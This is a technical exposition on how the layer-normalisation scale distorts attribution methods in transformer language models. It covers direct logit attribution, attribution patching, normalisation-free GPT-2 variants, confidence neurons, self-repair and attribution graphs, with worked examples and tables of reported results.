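The right-hand side is the component's gradient × input score at the final normalisation. These scores can't divide a logit among components, but here they predict the effect of removing a component better than the fixed-scale share does.

The ranking of the components is more reliable than the amounts attributed to them. Direct logit attribution and the direct effect can rank two components differently only if removing one changes the scale by a different factor than removing the other.

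The error measured on a single logit is also ambiguous. Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding shifts all the logits equally, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged but changes $L$, and with it the error. The error on the difference between two words' logits is unaffected, because the common offset cancels.

### The size of the error in GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues measured the error in GPT-2 Small, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They ran the model on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from a filtered version of The Pile, a large collection of text. For every attention head, they computed the direct effect and direct logit attribution on the logit of the correct next token. They then divided the average absolute difference between the two by the average absolute direct effect:

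| Model | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Small | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Fine-tuned, with normalisation | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| Fine-tuned, without normalisation | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

An error half the size of the effect is large for a method that people often use to estimate how much each head contributed to a prediction. The intervals for the first two models overlap so much that the increase after ordinary fine-tuning may not be real.

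The last row is zero because a constant scale means $s' = s$, so the error formula gives zero for every component and every text. This result confirms that the code works, but any model without the division would also give zero.

Baroni and colleagues divided one average by the other, instead of averaging the ratios, because they saw no consistent proportional relationship between the error and the size of the effect. The formula predicts this, since the error depends on the share of the other components. For the same reason, multiplying every score by the same factor can't correct direct logit attribution.

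The 49% figure doesn't show whether the estimates are usually too high or too low, or how often the heads would change places in a ranking. It is for single logits, so an offset common to all words could account for some of it. Many studies of GPT-2 use logit differences instead, and the figure for those might be higher or lower.

### Replacing the scale with a constant

The model without normalisation comes from a procedure that looks like the fixed-scale split but does something different. In an attribution, the analyst holds the scale at the value observed for that particular vector, so the model's output stays the same. Baroni and colleagues replaced the scale with one number for every token of every text:

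$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(y) = \gamma \odot \frac{y - m(y)}{\bar{s}} + \beta$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is an average of the scales over the tokens in a training batch. Replacing each vector's own scale with $\bar{s}$ makes the whole operation affine, but it changes the output for every vector whose scale is not $\bar{s}$, so the model needs more training to adapt.

Replacing all the normalisations at once damaged the model beyond repair, so the researchers replaced them one at a time and trained the model in between. They started with the normalisations before the feed-forward networks, from the first layer to the last. They then replaced those before attention, which they had split into two copies, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, because this made training more stable. They replaced the final normalisation last. In GPT-2 Small, they made the first replacement at training step 20, the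 others at intervals of two or three steps, and the last at step 104 of 300. Each step used about half a million tokens of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data.

They also added a penalty to the training objective for differences in scale between token positions, measured at the final normalisation. The penalty pushes the vectors toward a similar scale at every position, so that dividing by a constant harms the model's performance less. An earlier version of the procedure without the penalty worked for GPT-2 Small but failed on larger models.

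As a control, Baroni and colleagues trained further copies of each model for the same number of steps, with normalisation left in place and without the penalty. The table gives the average loss on the filtered Pile, where lower is better:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, with normalisation | Fine-tuned, without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
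| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The loss is the average negative log probability of the correct token. In GPT-2 Small, the gap of 0.065 between the last two columns means the model without normalisation typically gives the correct token about 6% less probability. In GPT-2 Large, the gap is only 0.009, and most of the increase over the original comes from fine-tuning. Training for longer didn't close the gap, which Baroni and colleagues take as a sign that normalisation has a small but lasting benefit.

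Training took little compute. The GPT-2 Small version took 1.5 hours on a graphics processor, and the version of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, took 26 hours. But the loss sometimes jumped so high that a run failed, most often while the normalisations on the value path were being replaced, and the larger models needed a lot of tuning.

The results also depend on filtering the test data, which removed sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without normalisation had a mean loss of 130.2, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. Baroni and colleagues attribute the high mean to extreme overconfidence on a very small number of sequences. A likely reason is that ordinary normalisation fixes the length of the final vector before the gain and shift, which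 limits how large any logit can become. A constant divisor imposes no such limit, so an unusual token with a very long vector can produce very large logits.

### Attribution patching

Many studies replace an activation instead of subtracting it. Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one detail. In the standard example, the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", so the right answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the corrupted prompt, overwrites one activation with its value from the clean prompt, and measures how far the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" shifts towards "Mary".

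This takes one run of the model per activation. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a cheaper estimate that uses a gradient:

$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a f(x_{\text{corr}}) \cdot (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})$$

Here $f$ is the logit difference, $a$ is the activation, and the gradient is computed on the corrupted run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every activation in the model. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for all the heads of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt.

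Offsets common to all words cancel in the logit difference, but some effects unrelated to the prompt remain. Nanda notes that the normalisation shift alone raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", a third of the total difference of 3. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped removes this effect.

In Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 Small, the estimate worked well for the outputs of attention heads and of most layers, but badly for the first feed-forward layer and for the whole residual stream. He considered normalisation "a particularly thorny non-linearity" and a major cause of the failure on the residual stream. The Jacobian of normalisation is zero along the direction of the vector being normalised, so the estimate ignores any change in that direction. A small patch in a high-dimensional space is usually almost perpendicular to that direction, so the estimate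 ignores little of it. When the patch replaces the whole vector, much of the change can lie along that direction. Nanda had expected the estimate to be almost perfect for patches near the last layer, where hardly any computation remains, and was surprised when it wasn't.

One can calculate the effect of patching the whole stream just before the final normalisation. Let $D_{\text{clean}}$ and $D_{\text{corr}}$ be the logit differences in the two runs, without constants, $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{corr}}$ the corresponding scales, and $r$ the correlation between the two stream vectors over their features.

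| Method | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Activation patching (exact) | $D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corr}}$ |
| Gradient, with the scale free to vary | $\frac{s_{\text{clean}}}{s_{\text{corr}}}\,(D_{\text{clean}} - r\,D_{\text{corr}})$ |
| Gradient, with the scale held fixed | $\frac{s_{\text{clean}}}{s_{\text{corr}}}\,D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corr}}$ |

When the differences are 3 and $-3$, with equal scales and $r = 0.5$, the true change is 6. The ordinary gradient gives 4.5 and the fixed-scale version gives 6. The ordinary gradient is the better approximation for removing a very small component, while the fixed-scale version is better for exchanging a whole vector for another of similar scale.

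Nanda suggested holding the scale constant as a possible remedy. He considered it sound if the model doesn't use normalisation to compute anything important, and badly wrong if it does.

### What happened when the normalisation was gone

If normalisation were the main obstacle, attribution patching should work much better in a model without it. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 John-and-Mary prompts with varied names, places and objects. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where the method is known to do badly, in the original GPT-2 Small and the two fine-tuned versions.

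For each layer, they summed the absolute errors of attribution patching over all token positions. They then compared the fine-tuned model with normalisation to the one without, counting a lower error without normalisation as a positive improvement. Averaged over layers, the improvement was $-0.026$, with a standard deviation of 0.082. The estimates were therefore very slightly worse without normalisation, but the difference was small compared with the variation between layers.

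Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from other non-linear operations. This is plausible, since a patch in an early layer passes through many attention softmaxes and feed-forward networks before it reaches the output. It also fits the finding by Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, that attribution patching has two separate classes of failure in which it misses important components. Still, the method can help researchers search for the parts of a model responsible for a task. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used it to estimate the importance of each connection in a model, and report that it identified those parts better than existing methods did.

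The negative result is limited in two ways. It is an average over layers, so early layers, where normalisation is one of dozens of non-linearities, count as much as the last ones, where Nanda saw the surprising result. The experiment also compares two sets of weights, and the fine-tuning that removed the division may have made other parts of the model more non-linear. A more direct test of Nanda's remedy would compare the original GPT-2's gradients with the scale free and with the scale fixed.

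The test doesn't show that direct logit attribution is accurate either. A direct effect involves no later attention or feed-forward layers, so the final normalisation is the only source of error, and that error is 49% in this model. For patches deep inside the network, the same non-linearity seems to cause only a small part of the error.

### What a fine-tuned substitute can show

A model without normalisation is convenient to study because each component's direct effect is exactly its share of the logit. Baroni and colleagues released their normalisation-free models partly so that others could use them in place of the original GPT-2. They describe the internals as similar but not identical, and so advise caution.

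Some evidence supports the substitution. Attribution patching gave very similar results across layers in all three versions of GPT-2 Small, which suggests that information about the names moves through each of them in much the same way. Their losses on ordinary text are also close.

Other measurements show that removing normalisation changes the models. GPT-2 Medium makes more confident predictions. The average entropy of its output, a measure of its uncertainty, falls from 2.86 to 2.53, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy rises from what appears to be 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints 0.0019 for the original model, but gives the interval as 0.018 to 0.020.) Certain neurons that regulate confidence stop working, and the very long vectors at the first token position disappear.

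An exact direct effect in the substitute therefore describes the substitute, not necessarily the original. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 in the substitute and a direct logit attribution of 0.8 in the original, the difference could come from the fixed-scale error in the original or from fine-tuning that changed what the head does. Telling these apart requires computing the direct effect in the original model, which is simple for any single component and doesn't require the substitute.

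The substitutes are better evidence about what normalisation is needed for. They show that models like GPT-2 can predict text almost as well without it. But the original model may use normalisation for something that the new model learned to do another way during retraining, so the experiment doesn't support the claim in the paper's first version that normalisation "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the abstract of a later workshop version, Baroni and colleagues say instead that normalisation is not essential for comparable performance, which is as much as the experiment supports. The experiment also covered only the GPT-2 family, whose largest member is small by current standards.

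### Fixed scales in attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used fixed scales on a larger model. Their paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs, which describe step by step how a model arrives at a word. They applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

The method first trains a replacement for the feed-forward networks, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of millions of units called features. (Earlier, "feature" meant an entry of a token's vector.) In the 18-layer model, only about a hundred features are typically active at any token position. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or a place in the text where an acronym should follow. On its own, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model predicts the same next token as the original on half of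 a set of test prompts.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term at each layer and position to restore whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They also hold the attention weights and every normalisation scale at their observed values. The adjusted model then reproduces all the original model's activations and outputs on that prompt exactly.

With the attention weights and scales fixed, each feature affects later features linearly. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$, its contribution to the input of feature $j$ is

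$$A_{i \to j} = a_i\, w_{i \to j}$$

where $w_{i \to j}$ collects all the routes between them that pass only through residual connections and attention heads. The contributions from all earlier features, token embeddings and error terms add up to the input of $j$. This is the fixed-scale split again, with features as the parts. Each contribution vector is projected onto the direction that the next feature reads.

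The error terms make the adjusted model match the original exactly on the studied prompt. They would do the same for any prompt and any transcoder, however poor, so the match is no evidence that the scales may be held fixed. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the adjusted model might work differently from the original, and compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and departs from it further away. They therefore test it by changing the activations.

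In the case studies, the researchers reversed the sign of selected groups of features and checked whether later groups responded as the graph predicted. For a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", reversing the features for "Digital" or for "Analytics" weakened a later group that promotes words starting with "DA". The results usually agreed with the graphs, but the tests are coarse because they change many features at once, check mainly the direction of the response, and use the range of layers where the intervention has the largest effect. The researchers also held the attention weights fixed, so the tests can't detect effects that pass through a change in attention.

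Ameisen and colleagues also ran two broader tests. In the first, they switched off one feature, measured the relative change in another, and compared this with the influence the graph assigned to the pair. The rank correlation was 0.72. In the second, they made the same change in the adjusted model and in the original and compared the responses. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer. The directions diverged gradually, but the sizes could become completely wrong.

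Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed scales cause the errors in size. The worked example shows how this can happen. Doubling $y_b$ changes the normalised vector as follows:

| | Change in the normalised vector | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Scale fixed at 2.236 | $(0, 0.894, 0, -0.894)$ | 1.265 |
| Scale recomputed (3.317) | $(-0.437, 0.457, 0.146, -0.166)$ | 0.670 |

Holding the scale fixed makes the response almost twice as long as it should be, and its cosine similarity with the correct response is 0.66. In a real model with fixed scales, each later layer receives a response that is already too large, and no normalisation shrinks it. The original model limits the disturbance by dividing by the enlarged scale at the entrance to every sub-layer.

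This is still a suspicion, because the adjusted model also differs from the original in its feed-forward computation, and the errors this causes grow over layers too. Larger transcoders, which reproduce the original activations more accurately, had worse errors in size, so reconstruction quality can't be the whole explanation. Letting the adjusted model recompute its scales after each change, while keeping everything else the same, would show how much of the error comes from the normalisations.

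## Effects that act only through the scale

Fixing the scales in an attribution graph probably distorts the size of the effects that remain in it, and removes the effects of some components altogether. Such a component adds a long vector in a direction that the unembedding nearly ignores. The vector hardly changes any logit directly, but it raises the scale of the final normalisation, which shrinks the contributions of all the other components. The component's share of the difference between two logits is close to zero when the scale is fixed, but removing the component from the model changes the probabilities.

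### A case with two words

This example reuses $a = (3, -3, 3, -3)$ and $b = (4, 4, -4, -4)$, with every gain equal to 1 and every shift equal to 0. Here $b$ is the output of one component, and $a$ is the sum of everything else in the final residual stream. The model's vocabulary has only two words, with unembedding rows $w_1 = (0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$ and $w_2 = -w_1$. Both rows are perpendicular to $b$, so $b$ adds nothing to either logit.

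| | Without $b$ | With $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 3 | 5 |
| Logits | $2$ and $-2$ | $1.2$ and $-1.2$ |
| Logit difference | 4 | 2.4 |
| Probability of the first word | 98.2% | 91.7% |
| Entropy of the output | 0.090 | 0.286 |
| Loss if the first word is correct | 0.018 | 0.087 |
| Loss if the second word is correct | 4.018 | 2.487 |

The fixed-scale split assigns the whole difference of 2.4 to $a$ and nothing to $b$, although $b$ lowered the difference by 1.6. This error doesn't cancel in logit differences, as a common offset would.

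Adding $b$ multiplies every logit by $3/5$. Raising the temperature, a setting that divides all the logits by one number, has the same effect. The ranking of the words stays the same, but the model becomes less confident. This raises the loss slightly when the favoured word is correct and lowers it a lot when that word is wrong.

### Confidence neurons

Researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2's last feed-forward layer with very large output weights but little apparent influence on the choice of word. This was puzzling because language models are usually trained with a penalty on large weights, so weights should stay large only if they are useful. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) traced much of these neurons' effect to the final scale in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They call the neurons entropy neurons, while Baroni and colleagues call them confidence neurons.

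The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small turns 768 features into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along each of 768 perpendicular directions. The values drop almost to zero around the 755th, so about a dozen directions barely affect the logits. The confidence neurons write almost only in those directions.

To separate the two paths, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation $n$ with its average $\bar{n}$. If $v$ is the neuron's vector of output weights, the final residual stream changes from $y$ to $y' = y + (\bar{n} - n)\,v$. They then computed the model's loss twice, once with the scale of the new vector and once with the old scale. Writing $\ell(y; s)$ for the loss when the final normalisation divides by $s$, the two effects are

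$$E_{\text{free}} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\ell(y; s(y)) - \ell(y'; s(y'))\bigr|, \qquad E_{\text{fixed}} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\ell(y; s(y)) - \ell(y'; s(y))\bigr|$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. The share of the effect that passes through the scale is $1 - E_{\text{fixed}}/E_{\text{free}}$. In the two-word case, replacing $b$ with zero and keeping the old scale changes nothing, so this share is 100%. (Stolfo and colleagues call $E_{\text{fixed}}$ the direct effect. Baroni and colleagues use that name for a change measured with the scale recomputed.)

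Stolfo and colleagues compared six confidence neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 randomly chosen neurons from the same layer, using 25,600 tokens of web text. Fixing the scale removed much of the confidence neurons' effect, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for the random neurons.

About 80% of the effect of such neurons passes through the scale in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. These percentages don't split the effect exactly, because $E_{\text{fixed}}$ and $E_{\text{free}}$ both average absolute changes. When the two paths change the loss in opposite directions, $E_{\text{fixed}}$ can exceed $E_{\text{free}}$.

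Stolfo and colleagues don't know why the models differ, but they suspect dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. A version of Pythia 160M trained with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the smallest ten or so, than an otherwise identical version trained without it.

The strongest confidence neuron in GPT-2 Small behaves much like $b$ in the example. Its activity slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents very high losses when the model is confidently wrong. It matters most in repeated text, where the model can predict the next word with high confidence. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model passages of 100 tokens twice in a row and, during the repeat, capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first occurrence. The entropy of the output fell by up to 70%, compared with up to 20% for short repeats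 in ordinary text. Direct logit attribution would attribute almost none of either change to this neuron.

### The same neurons without normalisation

If these neurons act through the scale, they should lose their effect in a model that divides by a constant. Baroni and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Medium. They found the same three leading confidence neurons in the original model and in versions fine-tuned with and without normalisation. In each model, they replaced the neurons' activations with their averages on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens.

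In the original model, ablating any of the three neurons raised the loss. The effect was smaller in the version fine-tuned with normalisation and disappeared in the version without it. Ablating all three together in the original model lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%, as expected of neurons that adjust confidence without changing which word the model ranks first.

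The effect disappears in the model without normalisation, which confirms the mechanism but follows almost directly from the set-up. That model's neurons still write mainly in directions that the unembedding ignores, and with a constant divisor, a last-layer neuron can affect the output only through directions that the unembedding reads. Stolfo and colleagues' intervention is stronger evidence because it changes only the scale and keeps the original weights.

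Losing these neurons explains only part of the overconfidence that follows the removal of normalisation. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three neurons in the original model accounts for roughly a quarter of the fall in entropy reported earlier. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three neurons in the fine-tuned control brought its entropy to about 2.785, the level of the model without normalisation, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. Baroni and colleagues suggest that attention and feed-forward layers may also estimate uncertainty less well when the size of their inputs varies more.

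The changes are much smaller in GPT-2 XL. Entropy is 2.396 in the original model and 2.381 without normalisation, and the typical gap between confidence and accuracy rises from 0.022 to 0.025. Baroni and colleagues describe this model as an exception because ablating its three leading confidence neurons increased confidence. But their results for GPT-2 Medium also show higher confidence, because entropy fell. They may have meant that confidence fell in GPT-2 XL.

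### Removing a head enlarges what remains

Confidence neurons raise the scale when they are active. Removing a component usually lowers it, which makes ablation harder to interpret. When researchers remove an attention head, the logit often falls by less than the head's contribution to it. Earlier work attributed this effect, called self-repair, to later layers compensating for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that part of it does not depend on later layers.

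They replaced a head's output with the same head's output on an unrelated text. For a head whose output goes straight to the final normalisation, the logit of the correct word changes by

$$\Delta L = \Bigl(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\Bigr) L + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta_{\text{head}}$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the scales before and after, $L$ is the original logit and $\Delta_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's fixed-scale share. If the replacement is zero, the gap between $\Delta L$ and $\Delta_{\text{head}}$ is exactly the error of direct logit attribution derived earlier. Rushing and Nanda also shift the logits so that their average is zero, which removes any offset common to all words.

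A small change in scale can outweigh the direct effect of removing a head with a small share of the logit. If the logit is 10 and removing a head lowers the scale by about 2%, a head with a share of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.31 when removed, so 38% of the loss appears to be repaired. Removing a head with a share of 0.1 raises the logit. No other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda saw something like the second case in a last-layer head of Pythia-160M. Replacing its output with zero could raise the logit of the correct word, even on tokens where the head had been supporting that word.

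The scale falls only if the head's original output made the stream longer than the replacement does. Rushing and Nanda expect this when a head strongly supports the correct word, because other components probably support it too and their vectors point in similar directions. They measured the effect for one head in Pythia-160M, and picked that head because it shows the effect well. On the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most, the scale fell in 90.66% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output from an unrelated text, 98.75% with its average output, and 100% with zero.

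Across models, they estimated the final scale's part in self-repair by subtracting the changes in the fixed-scale shares of all later heads and feed-forward layers from the total self-repair. The remainder averaged about 30% of the head's own share over many layers of most models.

The 30% figure depends heavily on how Rushing and Nanda computed it. They used only the top 2% of tokens for each head and limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, because the raw percentages were too extreme to average. They note that, with these limits, an average of 30% could also mean that the scale more than makes up for the head's loss in 30% of cases. They sometimes describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, but their calculation gives a share of the head's contribution. They advise treating the figure as evidence that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

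*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how much the scale accounts for the increase in other heads' contributions when some heads are removed. GPT-2 Small has "name-mover" heads that copy the right name in the John-and-Mary task, and backup heads that contribute more when the name movers are removed. The experiment removed the name movers twice, once with all the scales free and once with every scale held at its value in the intact model. With the scales held, the backup heads' contribution grew by 0.062 instead of 0.076, or 81% as much. The backup heads were therefore responding to the removal of the name movers, and rescaling inflated their response by about a quarter.

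Holding the scales fixed also made the backup heads easier to identify. The average change in the other heads fell from about zero to $-0.030$, because rescaling no longer enlarged them. The probability that a randomly chosen backup head grew more than a randomly chosen other head rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

### Long vectors at the first position

The scale also varies between token positions, and the first position differs most from the others. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first position grows in length from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, mainly through one attention head. Vectors at other positions are nearly ten times shorter.

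GPT-2 Medium has 1,024 features, so for a centred vector these lengths correspond to scales of about 16 and 112. If a later component adds a vector of length 50, its contribution to the normalised vector, ignoring the gain, has length 3.2 at the smaller scale and 0.44 at the larger. The whole normalised vector has length 32 in both cases. After layer 3, most components can therefore write to the first position without noticeably changing the next layer's normalised input there.

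Leaving out the scale makes the first position look far more important to the next layer than it is, because a head that attends to it reads a vector of ordinary length after normalisation. The first token receives at least 30% of the attention in 55.3% of the original model's heads.

Without normalisation, the first token's vector stays between about 300 and 500 in length through all the layers. A constant divisor would pass a long vector on at several times the usual size, so the model probably had to shrink it. The penalty on differences in scale also encouraged the shrinking, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without the penalty. The share of heads that favour the first token fell only to 45.3%, so the vector's length can't be the main reason for the attention it receives.

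Fixing the scale at the first position is safer than the scale's size suggests, because in a model like GPT-2 that position can attend only to itself, so no later token can affect its scale. Heimersheim and Turner (2023) point out in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* that the vectors at this position are always the same when a text starts with a standard marker.

At other positions the growth is gradual. Heimersheim and Turner measured that the residual stream vector in GPT-2 XL grows about 4.5% longer per layer between layers 5 and 41, which multiplies its length by almost 5. A vector written by an early component stays in the stream, but by layer 41 its share of the normalised vector is about a fifth of what it was at layer 5.

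Their preferred explanation is that a layer can't easily cancel old information because it receives only a normalised copy, without the scale, so adding longer vectors is easier. If they are right, later layers routinely weaken earlier contributions through the scale, and a fixed-scale split doesn't attribute this weakening to those later layers.

### Ways to account for the scale

One remedy is to report the scale as a separate contributor. For the effect of an intervention this is straightforward, and Rushing and Nanda's remainder is an example. For a single prediction, one needs a reference scale $s_0$, such as the average over many tokens:

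$$L = \frac{s}{s_0}\,L + \Bigl(1 - \frac{s}{s_0}\Bigr) L$$

The first term divides among the components as usual, with $s_0$ as the divisor, and the second is attributed to the scale. In the two-word case with $s_0 = 3$, the components contribute 4 to the logit difference and the scale contributes $-1.6$. With $s_0 = 4$, the contributions are 3 and $-0.6$, so the split depends on the reference. None of the studies discussed here reports the scale term, though *TPA* gives the final normalisation a term of its own.

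A separate term still doesn't show which component raised the scale. Several methods described earlier do assign that effect to the parts. For the logit difference of 2.4 they give:

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-scale split | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Gradient × input at the final normalisation | 1.54 | $-1.54$ | 0 |
| Effect of removing the part | 2.4 | $-1.6$ | 0.8 |
| Average over both orders | 3.2 | $-0.8$ | 2.4 |

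Every method except the fixed-scale split gives $b$ a negative score, but only the average over orders also preserves the sum. The studies of confidence neurons and self-repair didn't use this average, and it still has the computation and grouping drawbacks described earlier.

Stolfo and colleagues used interventions to trace one cause of a higher scale back through the network. On repeated text, the strongest confidence neuron in GPT-2 Small had an average activation of about 9. One earlier attention head helps the model continue repeated sequences. When they forced this head to attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation fell to roughly 4. This links the neuron to an earlier component but doesn't attribute the scale to individual input tokens.

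The best-supported remedy is to pair the split with an intervention and measure the intervention's effect twice, once with the scale free to change and once with it fixed. Stolfo and colleagues did this for single neurons, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* did it for groups of heads. Baroni and colleagues' comparison of direct logit attribution with the direct effect follows the same principle. For the final normalisation, this takes little compute because the rest of the network doesn't have to run again.

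Researchers disagree about which of the two measurements to prefer. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) treats rescaling as interference that hides a component's importance, so it holds the scale constant during backpropagation. Rushing and Nanda likewise suggest freezing normalisation during ablation. Holding the scale constant makes sense for a head that supports a particular word, since the rescaling that follows its removal is a side effect, but it would remove most of a confidence neuron's effect.

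Freezing the scale also creates inputs that the model never receives in normal use. In the two-word case, removing $b$ while keeping the scale at 5 leaves a normalised vector of length 1.2, whereas real normalisation always gives 2. At the end of the network this only shrinks the logits, but in earlier layers the next attention or feed-forward computation would receive a vector of the wrong length.
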